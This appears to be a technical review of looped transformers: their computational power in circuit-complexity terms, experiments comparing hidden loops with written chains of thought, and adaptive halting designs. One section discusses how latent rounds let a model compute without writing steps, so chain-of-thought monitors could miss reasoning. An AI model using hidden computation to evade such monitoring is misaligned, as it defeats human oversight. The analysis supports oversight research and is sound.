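Step 10, for instance, happens in round 2 at position 3 and needs symbol 4, which round 2 stored at position 1. The needed symbol is always six places back in the sequence, which is exactly two positions because each position has three rounds. In a queue of length eight, the symbol would be seven places back, in the cache of a different round.

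The text includes states 6, 9, 12 and 15 but not the states between them, such as 7 and 8. Two out of every three symbols exist only in the cache.

For a Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, the number of written tokens and the context window (the number of positions that the model can look back over) are at most proportional to

$$\text{tokens} \sim \frac{T\,S^{1/a}}{L}, \qquad \text{window} \sim \frac{S}{L}$$

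Here a is a whole number that the designer picks. A larger a means fewer queue steps for each step of the Turing machine but more attention heads. The loop count can grow at most in proportion to S^(1/a). For a machine with a million cells and a = 2, the costs come out roughly as follows, leaving aside constant factors:

| | No loop (L = 1) | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per Turing-machine step | 1,000 | 1 |
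| Context window | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of the block per Turing-machine step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positions stored in the cache, counted once per round | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The visible quantities shrink by a factor of L, while the work and the memory stay the same. Because L is capped, however, the bound on written tokens never falls much below one per step of the original Turing machine. The loop removes the overhead of converting the machine to queues, but a program that takes a million steps would still write about a million tokens. This construction therefore doesn't show that a looped model of fixed size can compress long reasoning into a short text.

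Zhou and Lu acknowledge other limits. Before the model writes anything, its cache must already contain the initial contents of the queues, spread over all the rounds. In the example, symbols 0, 1 and 2 must be at position 0, one in each round's cache. A model that reads a prompt normally gets one token at each position, and Zhou and Lu don't prove that reading a prompt this way would fill the cache correctly. Their totals also exclude the work of filling it. The proof for standard attention relies on 32-bit arithmetic that rounds the weight of every wrong position to exactly zero. The tokens are machine states rather than words, and the paper contains no experiments.

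Their suggestions about real language models are therefore conjecture, and they label them as such. They think that looped models could move a substantial part of a chain of thought into hidden states, and that developers could use the loop count to set how much unwritten computation a model does. They also warn that a model might struggle to learn these steps when L is large, because ordinary training checks predictions one token at a time and would never directly check most of the steps.

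### Trained loops compared with written reasoning

Experiments on trained models can test that last conjecture, at least for small loop counts. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, June 2026) presents LOTUS, a method with almost the same layout as Theorem 5.4. It places a row of dummy tokens between the question and the answer and runs the whole model over them for several rounds. Each round starts from the dummy tokens' own vectors plus the hidden states from the round before. After the last round, the model writes its answer directly. All the models ran six rounds, and the two larger ones had 150 dummy tokens, in six groups of 25.

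During training, Fan and colleagues gave the model a correct worked solution to each problem. After the last round, each group of dummy positions had to predict the tokens of one step of that solution, all in parallel, and the model also had to get the answer right. They trained on 385,000 grade-school maths problems with solutions written as short expressions, and tested on GSM8K. For comparison, they list models trained on the same problems to write out the steps, and others trained to answer at once. The scores are percentages:

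| Model | Answer at once | Written steps | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

At three billion parameters, written steps raised the score by 33.2 points and the hidden rounds raised it by 31.7. An earlier method that produces its hidden vectors one after another, with the same number of sequential steps, did about as well as written reasoning in GPT-2 but reached only 62.3% in the largest model. On three other sets of maths problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9% in the largest model, compared with 62.1% for written steps, although it scored a point lower than written steps on the set with the hardest arithmetic.

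Six rounds were enough even though the written solutions have many more than six tokens. About 99% of the GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, so the number of rounds matches the number of steps, not the number of tokens. These problems need fewer rounds than the theorem's one per token, presumably because a model can work out many of the tokens within a step at once. The result is limited evidence about longer reasoning, because LOTUS has a fixed number of groups and has to write out any steps after the sixth.

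The number of rounds mattered a great deal. Fan and colleagues trained separate versions of the largest model with two to six rounds, and also took the six-round model and stopped it early:

| Rounds run | Trained with this many | Trained with six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The right-hand column shows that two or three rounds can do more than the left-hand column suggests. The same network can score 40.0% with two rounds, but training it with two rounds found weights that score only 14.6%. This is the gap between what a loop could compute and what training finds, which Theorem 5.4 leaves open. Adding a seventh round to the six-round model after training didn't help, as its score went from 70.0% to 69.3%.

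One result bears on Zhou and Lu's worry about steps that training never checks. When Fan and colleagues trained the largest model only to get the answers right, without worked solutions, it scored 63.3%, 25 points more than the model that answers at once. Some of that gain may come from the 150 extra positions rather than the loop, and the Llama models had surely seen plenty of written reasoning before. Even so, the model learned to use its hidden rounds well without anyone showing it the steps. It is unknown whether that would work with hundreds of rounds.

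A test on programming, published in October 2026, looks just as favourable at first sight. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, built a method named LLoCoT on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. It runs the whole model twice over 64 hidden slots before the answer begins. In training, a separate network compresses a written line of reasoning into 64 vectors, and the loop learns to predict them from the question alone. The averages below cover two sets of short programming problems and a stricter version of each:

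| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 57.3 |
| Answers only | 62.7 |
| Written reasoning, then answers | 63.2 |
| LLoCoT | 63.6 |

The loop matches written reasoning here, but written reasoning adds only half a point to training on answers alone, so the loop had very little to replace. A simpler version of LLoCoT scored 62.9 with a single pass over the slots, 63.2 with three and 61.7 with eight, so extra rounds did not help reliably. The margins of error on the individual tests are between about 0.6 and 1.1 points and don't include variation between training runs. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether loops can do the work of a chain of thought on problems that need one.

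On the harder programming problems in LiveCodeBench, however, Yang and colleagues' two-round coding model gained far more from writing out its reasoning than from its second round. Unlike LOTUS, that model was not trained to put its reasoning into the loop, so the two results are not directly comparable. But no result here shows a loop replacing a long chain of thought on a hard problem. The successes are on school maths, with models of at most three billion parameters and a loop count chosen in advance.

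Developers have a reason to keep trying because loops can be faster than written reasoning. Grau García and colleagues counted an average of 81.5 forward passes for the written reasoning and two for LLoCoT. This reduction cut the wait before the answer began from 3.17 seconds to 0.09. LLoCoT did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in total, but did far more of it in parallel. The whole response was only about a quarter faster because producing the answer still took most of the time.

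### What the length of the text can reveal

The most direct consequence for monitoring is that these models can reason without writing out their steps. LOTUS and LLoCoT go from question to answer with no written steps. Grau García and colleagues warn that this may make a model's reasoning harder to inspect, and they call for other safety checks before deployment.

When a looped model does write a chain of thought, its length has to be read together with the loop count. A model that applies a block of k layers L times for each token, and writes N tokens, can apply up to

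$$N \times k \times L$$

layers in sequence along the way. An ordinary 40-layer model that writes 600 tokens and a 40-layer block that runs four times per token and writes 150 both reach 24,000. Judged by length alone, the looped model would seem to have done a quarter of the reasoning.

Longer written solutions can also make a model seem to have done more work than it has. Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison with solutions written in full sentences instead of short expressions. The three-billion-parameter model that wrote out its steps took 964 milliseconds to write them, up from 339, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.5% to 68.4%. Most of the additional text was wording. LOTUS scored 68.1% in this version, and its six rounds took 141 milliseconds, only slightly more than the previous 133.

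A short chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model did little computation, and even a long one may leave steps out. In Zhou and Lu's construction, every written state is one that the machine passed through, but a monitor reading the text would miss anything that happens entirely between two written states. The number of steps that fit between them grows with the loop count.

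## Where loops and written steps differ in power

A looped transformer can match a chain of thought by running one round for each written step, as long as the chain contains no randomness. On many problems it needs far fewer rounds, because each round updates every position at once, while a written step adds a single token. The advantage of written steps is that the software chooses their tokens partly at random. Complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources a problem needs grow with the size of its input, makes both differences precise.

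### Circuits and the limit on fixed depth

The theory compares transformers with circuits. A circuit passes bits through simple gates, with no cycles, so each gate computes once. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate, the standard kind of threshold gate, outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates on one level work at the same time, depth measures how long the circuit takes to run, while size measures how much hardware it needs.

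A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length n requires a family of circuits, one for each n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve with majority gates if the depth is the same for every n and the size grows no faster than some power of n. In TCᵏ, the depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵏ. For an input of about a million bits, log n is 20 (to base 2, as throughout) and (log n)² is 400, so even these circuits are shallow compared with the length of their inputs. The classes TC⁰, TC¹, TC² and so on make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel.

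A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer multiplies and divides numbers and adds up long lists of them, all of which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a fixed number, so the total depth doesn't grow with the input's length.

The result allows about log n bits per number, and Li and colleagues prove it for fixed-point arithmetic with rounding after every addition. They leave open whether it also holds for floating-point numbers when precision grows in this way. If precision stays constant, they prove a tighter limit called AC⁰, which allows no majority gates. A network within this limit can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s.

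Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n.

Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is composing shuffles of five objects, which Barrington proved in 1986 to be as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and that most researchers think is larger. When Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task without a chain of thought, most scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Another such problem is graph connectivity, deciding whether a route leads from one point in a network to another. Solving systems of linear equations and evaluating an arbitrary circuit appear harder still, and no TCᵏ contains them unless NC includes everything that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that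 any of these problems lies outside TC⁰, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems with polynomial-time programs.

Writing a token gets around the limit because, as Li and colleagues put it, this resets the depth of a result to zero. They prove that a constant-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates in T written steps by writing one gate's output at each step.

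### Node by node or level by level

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) represent a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow passes a result to an operation that uses it. A chain of thought can evaluate the graph one node at a time, writing down each result once the results it depends on are in the text, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's size. A loop can evaluate all the nodes on one level in a single round, so the number of rounds is proportional to the graph's depth.

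Suppose the task is to compose 64 shuffles. Grouping doesn't affect the answer, so a model can combine the shuffles in 32 pairs, then combine the results in 16 pairs, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes 63 operations on six levels. Now suppose the task is to square a number 64 times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by some large number each time. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, and for suitable divisors cryptographers know of no shortcut. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

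| | Operations | Levels | Written steps | Loop rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree with 64 inputs | 63 | 6 | 63 | 6 |
| Chain of 64 squarings | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

On the tree, the loop needs about a tenth as many rounds as the chain of thought needs steps. With about a million inputs, the loop would need 20 rounds instead of about a million steps. The chain of squarings has only one node per level, so the loop loses this advantage.

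Counting a round as equal to a written step favours the loop because each round updates every position. If each of the tree's 64 inputs has its own position, six rounds take 384 position updates, while a chain of thought takes 64 to read the input and about 63 more to write the steps. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that a round and a written step take about the same time. A written step does little arithmetic but has to fetch the whole cache from memory, which leaves the processor idle much of the time, whereas a round keeps it busy.

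They also trained both kinds of model on four tasks that parallel work can speed up. Below the problem sizes, the table gives the percentage of correct answers for each number of loop rounds or written steps:

| | Composing group elements | Graph connectivity | Evaluating arithmetic | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 64 | 32 | 32/16 | 32/16 |
| 2 rounds | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
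| 4 rounds | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 rounds | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 rounds | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 written steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The scores for composing group elements, which is the same kind of task as composing shuffles, fit the theory very closely. A balanced tree over 64 elements has six levels, and the looped model fails with four rounds and succeeds with six. Chain of thought succeeded with 32 steps instead of 63, one for each composition, because a forward pass can do more than one operation before writing the next step.

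The last two columns are harder to interpret. Xu and Sato list two problem sizes there, and the smaller one is apparently for chain of thought. If so, the loop's lead on arithmetic would be more impressive. Chain of thought still scored best on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, but it used 64 steps to the loop's eight rounds.

### Equal numbers of rounds and steps

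These methods show what is enough to solve a problem. To show that written steps can't do as well as loops with the same count, the theory also needs an upper limit on the chain of thought. Xu and Sato prove both halves, for every whole number k from 1 upwards:

$$\mathrm{Loop}\big[(\log n)^k \text{ rounds}\big] = \mathrm{TC}^k, \qquad \mathrm{CoT}\big[(\log n)^k \text{ steps}\big] \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^{k-1}$$

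The equivalence between loops and threshold circuits is fairly direct. Each round is a fixed stack of layers, which fits in a threshold circuit of constant depth, so (log n)ᵏ rounds fit in a circuit whose depth is proportional to (log n)ᵏ. Conversely, a wide enough loop can evaluate one level of a circuit in each round. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves the same equivalence for any number of rounds that grows as a power of n.

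The limit on written steps comes from an argument by Li and colleagues. Suppose a model writes log n tokens from a vocabulary of two. There are only

$$2^{\log n} = n$$

texts that it could write. A circuit can lay all of them out side by side and check, for every token in every text, whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs the answer that goes with it. None of the checks has to wait for another, so the depth stays constant. A model that writes log n tokens therefore remains in TC⁰, just like a model that writes none.

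Xu and Sato extend this to longer chains by cutting (log n)ᵏ steps into blocks of log n steps each. A constant-depth circuit can replace each block, and the (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks run in sequence, so the whole chain is in TCᵏ⁻¹. For an input of 1,024 bits, log n is 10, so with k = 2 the 100 written steps become ten blocks of ten.

The same trick fails for loops because a hidden state has too many possible values to try in parallel. Even a state with 1,000 one-bit entries has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The proof depends on a written token passing on very little information.

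This result describes growth as n increases, so it doesn't imply that ten written steps are useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about n^15.6 possible texts of log₂ n tokens. That number is polynomial in n, but for n = 1,024, where each text is ten tokens long, it is roughly 10⁴⁷.

Loops are strictly more powerful than written steps at equal counts only if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which nobody has proved. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, and the assumption is about as safe as the belief that fixed-depth transformers can't compose long sequences of shuffles, which rests on a similar conjecture.

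The loop's advantage over an equal number of written steps also applies only when both counts are small. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, but a number proportional to n adds real power. Li and colleagues show that a chain of thought can solve everything in P if the number of steps grows polynomially with n. A loop that runs (log n)ᵏ rounds can't do that for any k unless NC and P are the same.

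### One set of weights for every input length

Xu and Sato's result depends on two generous assumptions, that the model's width can grow with the input and that each input length can have its own weights. Their chain-of-thought model needs only enough parameters to compute a single node of the graph, while their looped model needs that many for every node, so it saves time by being as large as the whole computation. Zhou and Lu kept their looped model at a constant size, which is why they could trade one round for only one written step.

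Allowing a new model for each input length means that a family of models can solve problems no computer program can. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. The input is a row of N ones, and the question is whether the Nth program in some fixed list of all programs ever stops. No program can answer this for every N, but a family of circuits can, because each length has only one possible input and the correct answer can be built into the circuit for that length. Nobody could actually construct such a family.

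Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that loops add power even without these assumptions. Their looped transformers have the same weights and width at every input length, and only the loop count changes. One result covers regular languages, the yes-or-no questions that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one pass over the input. For example, a machine needs only 120 states to tell whether a sequence of shuffles returns five objects to their original places. For any regular language, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with a looped block of eight layers followed by nine closing layers. It answers correctly at every input length n if the block runs log n times, rounded up.

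Much of the work in this construction goes into coordination. Each position has to find out what part it plays in the current round, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that seven layers are enough to divide small whole numbers, which lets it do so. An ordinary network with a separate layer for every depth can build the round number into its weights instead. It therefore needs fewer layers than the loop applies, though a longer input may require a new network:

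| Input length | Layers the loop applies | Layers in an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 57 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 169 | 85 |

The two columns come from the formulas 8 log n + 9 and 4 log n + 5. Both grow logarithmically, so the power comes from the growing depth and not from the shared weights, which here require extra layers.

Their experiments support this, since the transformers they trained had no loops at all. The task was to give the running result of a sequence drawn from the 60 even shuffles of five objects. For each network they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate. In networks with 6 to 24 layers, the required depth followed

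$$\text{depth} = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8$$

Doubling the length of the sequence took about five more layers. At a fixed depth of six layers, doubling the width added only about seven positions. On these fitted lines, a 24-layer network tracks about 310 shuffles, and a six-layer network would need hidden states with more than 500 trillion numbers to do the same. That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the four widths used for the fit, which were between 128 and 1,024, but the contrast between depth and width is clear.

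### Doubling the length of a route

Merrill and Sabharwal's other construction solves graph connectivity, and it shows in detail how a loop gets so much done in few rounds. The input is a table with a row and a column for each of n points, which shows which points have a direct link. At the start, the network knows all routes of at most one link. In each round it checks, for every pair of points i and j, whether some midpoint k has a known route from i and a known route to j:

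$$\text{route}_{2m}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\ \text{route}_{m}(i,k) \text{ and } \text{route}_{m}(k,j)$$

The maximum length of the known routes doubles each round, from 1 to 64 after six rounds, which is enough for 64 points. The construction has 17 opening layers, a two-layer block that runs six times, and one closing layer, so it applies 30 layers in all.

The looped transformer checks all the midpoints in a round at once, so it needs space to store the results. Merrill and Sabharwal provide this by adding blank tokens to the end of the input, one for each combination of start point i, midpoint k and end point j. For 64 points, the input is a table of 4,096 entries followed by 262,144 blank tokens. The loop saves time but uses much more memory, much like the wide model in Xu and Sato's theorem.

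Blank tokens alone don't raise the limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The tokens give the network more room but no more depth. This agrees with an older experiment that Li and colleagues mention, in which a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered at once.

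With loops added, the same paper proves Xu and Sato's equation under much weaker assumptions. Transformers with fixed weights, a polynomial number of blank tokens and a loop count proportional to (log n)ᵏ solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, for k ≥ 1. Again, each problem in TCᵏ must have a circuit family that a simple program can construct, which rules out oddities like the one about programs that stop.

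The proof uses a simplified form of attention, in which each head reads only the best-matching positions and averages any ties. Svete and colleagues extend the result to ordinary softmax attention, although they let a simple program adjust the weights to the input length. They also find that extra width makes no difference once the network has blank tokens and enough bits to distinguish positions. But if the number of bits per number stays constant, the loop reaches only ACᵏ, which allows no majority gates. The link between loop count and circuit depth holds under several different sets of assumptions, all of which let memory grow with the problem.

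### What written steps gain from chance

All these results concern models that always give the same output for the same input. Sampling makes written steps partly random, which can make some problems easier.

One example is estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. Take 100 yes-or-no variables and several short lists of conditions on them, and call a setting of the variables a solution if it meets every condition on at least one list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to consider, and nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions exactly. A program that makes random choices can still estimate the number C. For any error ε and failure rate δ, it can produce an estimate Ĉ with

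$$\Pr\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,C \le \hat{C} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, 1/ε and log(1/δ). It does so by drawing settings at random in a suitable way, checking them and keeping a tally. Nobody has found a deterministic method with the same guarantee.

A model that writes its reasoning can run this procedure, because each sampled token can serve as a coin flip and the text can hold the tally. A looped model that answers without writing can sample its answer, but the input determines everything it computes beforehand. Xu and Sato prove that if some problems allow randomised estimates of this kind but no equivalent deterministic ones, then a chain of thought with polynomially many steps can make estimates that no loop with polynomially many rounds can. The proof covers problems whose solutions can be built piece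 by piece from smaller versions of the same problem. It also extends to drawing a solution at random, with all solutions about equally likely.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that loops can imitate a chain of thought, because that theorem leaves out sampling. But the assumption here is less secure than the one about circuits. Many complexity theorists suspect that pseudorandom numbers, which a deterministic program can compute, could replace the coin flips in every efficient algorithm, and that would close the gap.

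The advantage also comes from randomness, not from writing itself. A loop that received random bits along with its input could use them in the same way, and a looped model that writes a chain of thought already samples tokens. Xu and Sato trained models to estimate solution counts and to sample random colourings of graphs, and report that chains of thought did better than loops. In the counting task, however, the chains could average over many independent trials while the loops had only one, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

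### Loop counts that stay fixed and loop counts that grow

A model that loops eight times on every input remains in TC⁰, because eight times a constant depth is still constant. If the loop count grows with log n, the model reaches TC¹, which probably contains problems that no fixed-depth transformer can solve at every length. An ordinary network whose depth grew at the same rate would gain as much power. The loop's advantage is practical, since one set of weights can run to any depth, while an ordinary network has to be rebuilt whenever an input needs more layers than it has.

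Knowing that a model stays in TC⁰ offers little reassurance for chain-of-thought monitoring, because the class describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real inputs are finite. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, an ordinary 85-layer network with suitable weights could track a million shuffles without writing anything, although no fixed-depth network can do so at every length. Deep networks, looped or not, have little difficulty with problems that halve in size each round.

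Looping helps less with long chains of steps that have no shortcut. A 40-layer block that runs eight times applies 320 layers, which is a lot for a balanced tree but very few for 100,000 squarings in a row. With a fixed loop count, a model that finds no shortcut has to write down intermediate results.

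## Letting the model choose its depth at run time

Unrolling turns a loop into an ordinary network only if the loop count has a known limit. Descriptions of looped models tend to conflate three kinds of flexibility: the count may vary by input or by token, whoever runs the trained model may be able to set the count higher than it ever was in training, or the count may have no limit.

The unrolling argument still applies when the number of rounds varies, as long as it has a maximum. If a model picks between one and four rounds for each token, an ordinary network can do the same by containing all four rounds, with a switch after each one that carries a finished result unchanged to the output. Raising the model's count from four to eight after training gives an eight-round network, which can also be unrolled. The argument fails only for a loop with no maximum, because for any given ordinary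 network, some input may need more layers than it has.

### Scores that tell a token when to stop

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, took its stopping rule from Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time. Each token gets a halting score after every round. The model averages its results over the rounds, weighted by these scores, and training penalizes extra rounds. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested this rule on graph connectivity. The number of rounds barely grew with the length of the route, and accuracy fell to chance on routes of eight links or more.

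The best-known recent design is Ouro, a pair of open models from ByteDance and several universities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, the larger 2.6 billion in 48, and both run the whole stack up to four times. After round t, a small gate reads the hidden state and gives λ_t, the probability of stopping there for a token that has got that far. The probability of having stopped by round t is then

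$$P(t) = 1 - (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_t)$$

for the first three rounds, and 1 at round four. The token stops at the first round where P(t) reaches a threshold q, which the operator picks. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, P(t) goes from 0.1 to 0.46 to 0.784, so the token stops after two rounds with q = 0.3 and after three with q = 0.5.

Gates like this are hard to train. Later rounds usually predict better, so the gate shifts its weight towards the last one, which then gets more of the training signal and improves further. To counter this feedback, Zhu and colleagues reward the gate for spreading its probability over all the rounds. In a second stage, they freeze the language model and train only the gate, teaching it to continue roughly when another round would cut the prediction loss by more than 0.005. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model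 scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 rounds and 67.35% with all four. A cruder rule, which stops when the hidden state has nearly stopped changing, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

A year later, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, studied the gate in practice. Hardly any tokens stopped after one round. Most stopped after two or three, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same depth as the token before. In the versions of Ouro trained to write out their reasoning, a threshold of 0.3 made nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated ones stop after exactly two rounds. Mishra and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the reward for spreading probability, which applies to every token separately and so pushes easy and hard tokens towards the same spread. They propose applying the reward to the average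 over a whole batch of tokens instead, so that individual tokens can differ.

They also found that early stopping in Ouro saves no work. A token that stops after two rounds leaves no cache entries for rounds three and four, and a later token that goes deeper needs to read them. The released code therefore computes all four rounds for every token anyway. Mishra and colleagues' remedy is to let later tokens read the deepest entries that exist. With this change, they tested the larger reasoning model on six hard benchmarks in maths, science and programming:

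| Rounds per token | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 for every token | 48.9 |
| 2.3 on average, chosen by the gate | 58.5 |
| 3 for every token | 61.8 |
| 3.0 on average, chosen by the gate | 62.0 |
| 4 for every token | 62.1 |

Running a minority of tokens for one or two extra rounds improved results by almost ten points. But at an average of three rounds per token, choosing the depth for each token did no better than giving every token three rounds.

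A learned gate may not be necessary. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models with up to six rounds on arithmetic modulo 23. Some were trained with a fixed weight on each round's loss, and after training a simple rule stopped the loop once the prediction looked confident enough. This approach often matched or beat learned gates. Popescu and colleagues attribute the gates' weakness mainly to the fact that a gate both picks the stopping round and sets how much each round learns, so it can degrade the states it has to choose between. Ouro's gate was competitive with simple rules, though not always the best.

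TaH2, a method from September 2026, trains the gate and the language model together. You, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, built it on Qwen3 models, the smallest being the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. When a token stops in training, the software runs one more round just to measure whether the prediction would have improved, and the gate learns from the answer. You and colleagues trained a separate model for each ceiling and averaged its scores over ten benchmarks:

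| Ceiling on rounds | Average score | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loop) | 37.7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 2.37 |

A version that always ran four rounds scored 40.3 and used nearly four times the compute of the model with no loop. Stopping early used less compute and was slightly more accurate. You et al. give a plausible reason. They built a model on Ouro's design with two fixed rounds. The second round changed the prediction loss by no more than 0.001 for 52% of tokens and made it worse for another 22%, so only about a quarter of tokens got any real benefit.

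### Training with a random number of rounds

All of these models have a ceiling that training fixed. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, doesn't. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it two opening layers, a looped block of four layers and two closing layers, so r rounds apply 4r + 4 layers. With e for the output of the opening layers and R for the block, the loop computes

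$$s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,r$$

The starting state s₀ is random. The block receives e again in every round because otherwise the result would depend on s₀. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeated small steps and also needs the data at each step.

During training, the software drew a new loop count at random for each small batch. The counts averaged 32, with most below that and a few much higher. To save memory, the software backpropagated through only the last eight loops. None of the weights depend on the loop number, so the operator can run the block as many times as they like.

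Huginn has no gate, but it can stop when its predicted probabilities hardly change from one round to the next (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.0005). Huginn wasn't trained to do this, yet the number of rounds it uses still varies with the type of question. On MMLU, it took about 3.5 more rounds per token on moral scenarios than on high-school maths. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 5.56 with early stopping and 5.63 without. When a token goes deeper than the tokens before it, it reads the deepest cache entries available for them. Mishra and colleagues later applied the same remedy to Ouro.

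### What a loop without a ceiling could compute

Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that looping can turn even a shallow transformer into a programmable computer (recounted in Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, *Inside the Loop*, 2026). A computer's processor is a fixed circuit that repeatedly reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result. In a looped transformer, the block can serve as that circuit, with the program and its data in the hidden states. The same weights can then run a different program when given a different input.

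A real computer has a limited memory, and so does a loop. Suppose the hidden states cover n positions with d numbers each, and each number takes b bits. They can then take at most

$$2^{\,n\,d\,b}$$

different values. If the loop runs for more rounds than that, some value has to occur twice. The block always does the same thing to the same state, so everything after the second occurrence repeats what came after the first. A state of three bits has eight possible values, for example, and a loop over it must begin repeating itself within eight rounds. A loop that hasn't stopped by then never will.

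Some designs add a round counter or a running total of stopping probabilities, but these also take up bits, so they only enlarge the state. Fresh random numbers in every round would break the cycle, but Huginn draws random numbers only at the start. In early tests, Geiping and colleagues found that adding noise at each round didn't help.

In a model of realistic size, the hidden state can take so many values that the eventual repetition of one puts no practical limit on running time. Huginn's hidden state has 5,280 numbers per position. At 16 bits each, one position holds 84,480 bits and can take about 10^25,431 values. Memory is a much tighter limit, because however long the loop runs, it cannot carry out a computation that needs more working memory than the model has. While Huginn generates a token, only the newest position changes, because the results for earlier positions are already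 in the cache. Its working memory for that token is about 10.6 kilobytes, plus a cache it can read but not alter. Across the 4,096 positions of its training texts, the hidden states total about 43 megabytes.

Writing tokens reduces this problem, since every token adds a position and new cache entries. Some loops can also add memory as they run. In TaH2, each round can read what the same token stored in earlier rounds, so the stored data grows with the loop count. Such a loop doesn't have to repeat itself until it fills the hardware's available memory.

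### Accuracy from one round to 64

None of this shows that trained models use the depth they have. Huginn is a good test because its training covered a wide range of loop counts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Easy and SciQ), exam questions (MMLU) and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande):

| Rounds | Layers applied | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU | WinoGrande |
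|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 23.3 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 24.9 | 55.6 |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4 | 93.6 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 59.4 |

Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the others. Huginn needs several rounds to do anything useful, but on the easier tests most of the gain comes by the eighth. On GSM8K, when it could write out its reasoning and its answers were read in the more lenient way, its score rose from zero with one round to 42.1% with 32.

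Geiping and colleagues report 47.2% on GSM8K at 64 rounds. They got that score with a different set of weights, averaged from many points late in training, so the extra 32 rounds may have contributed little or nothing to it.

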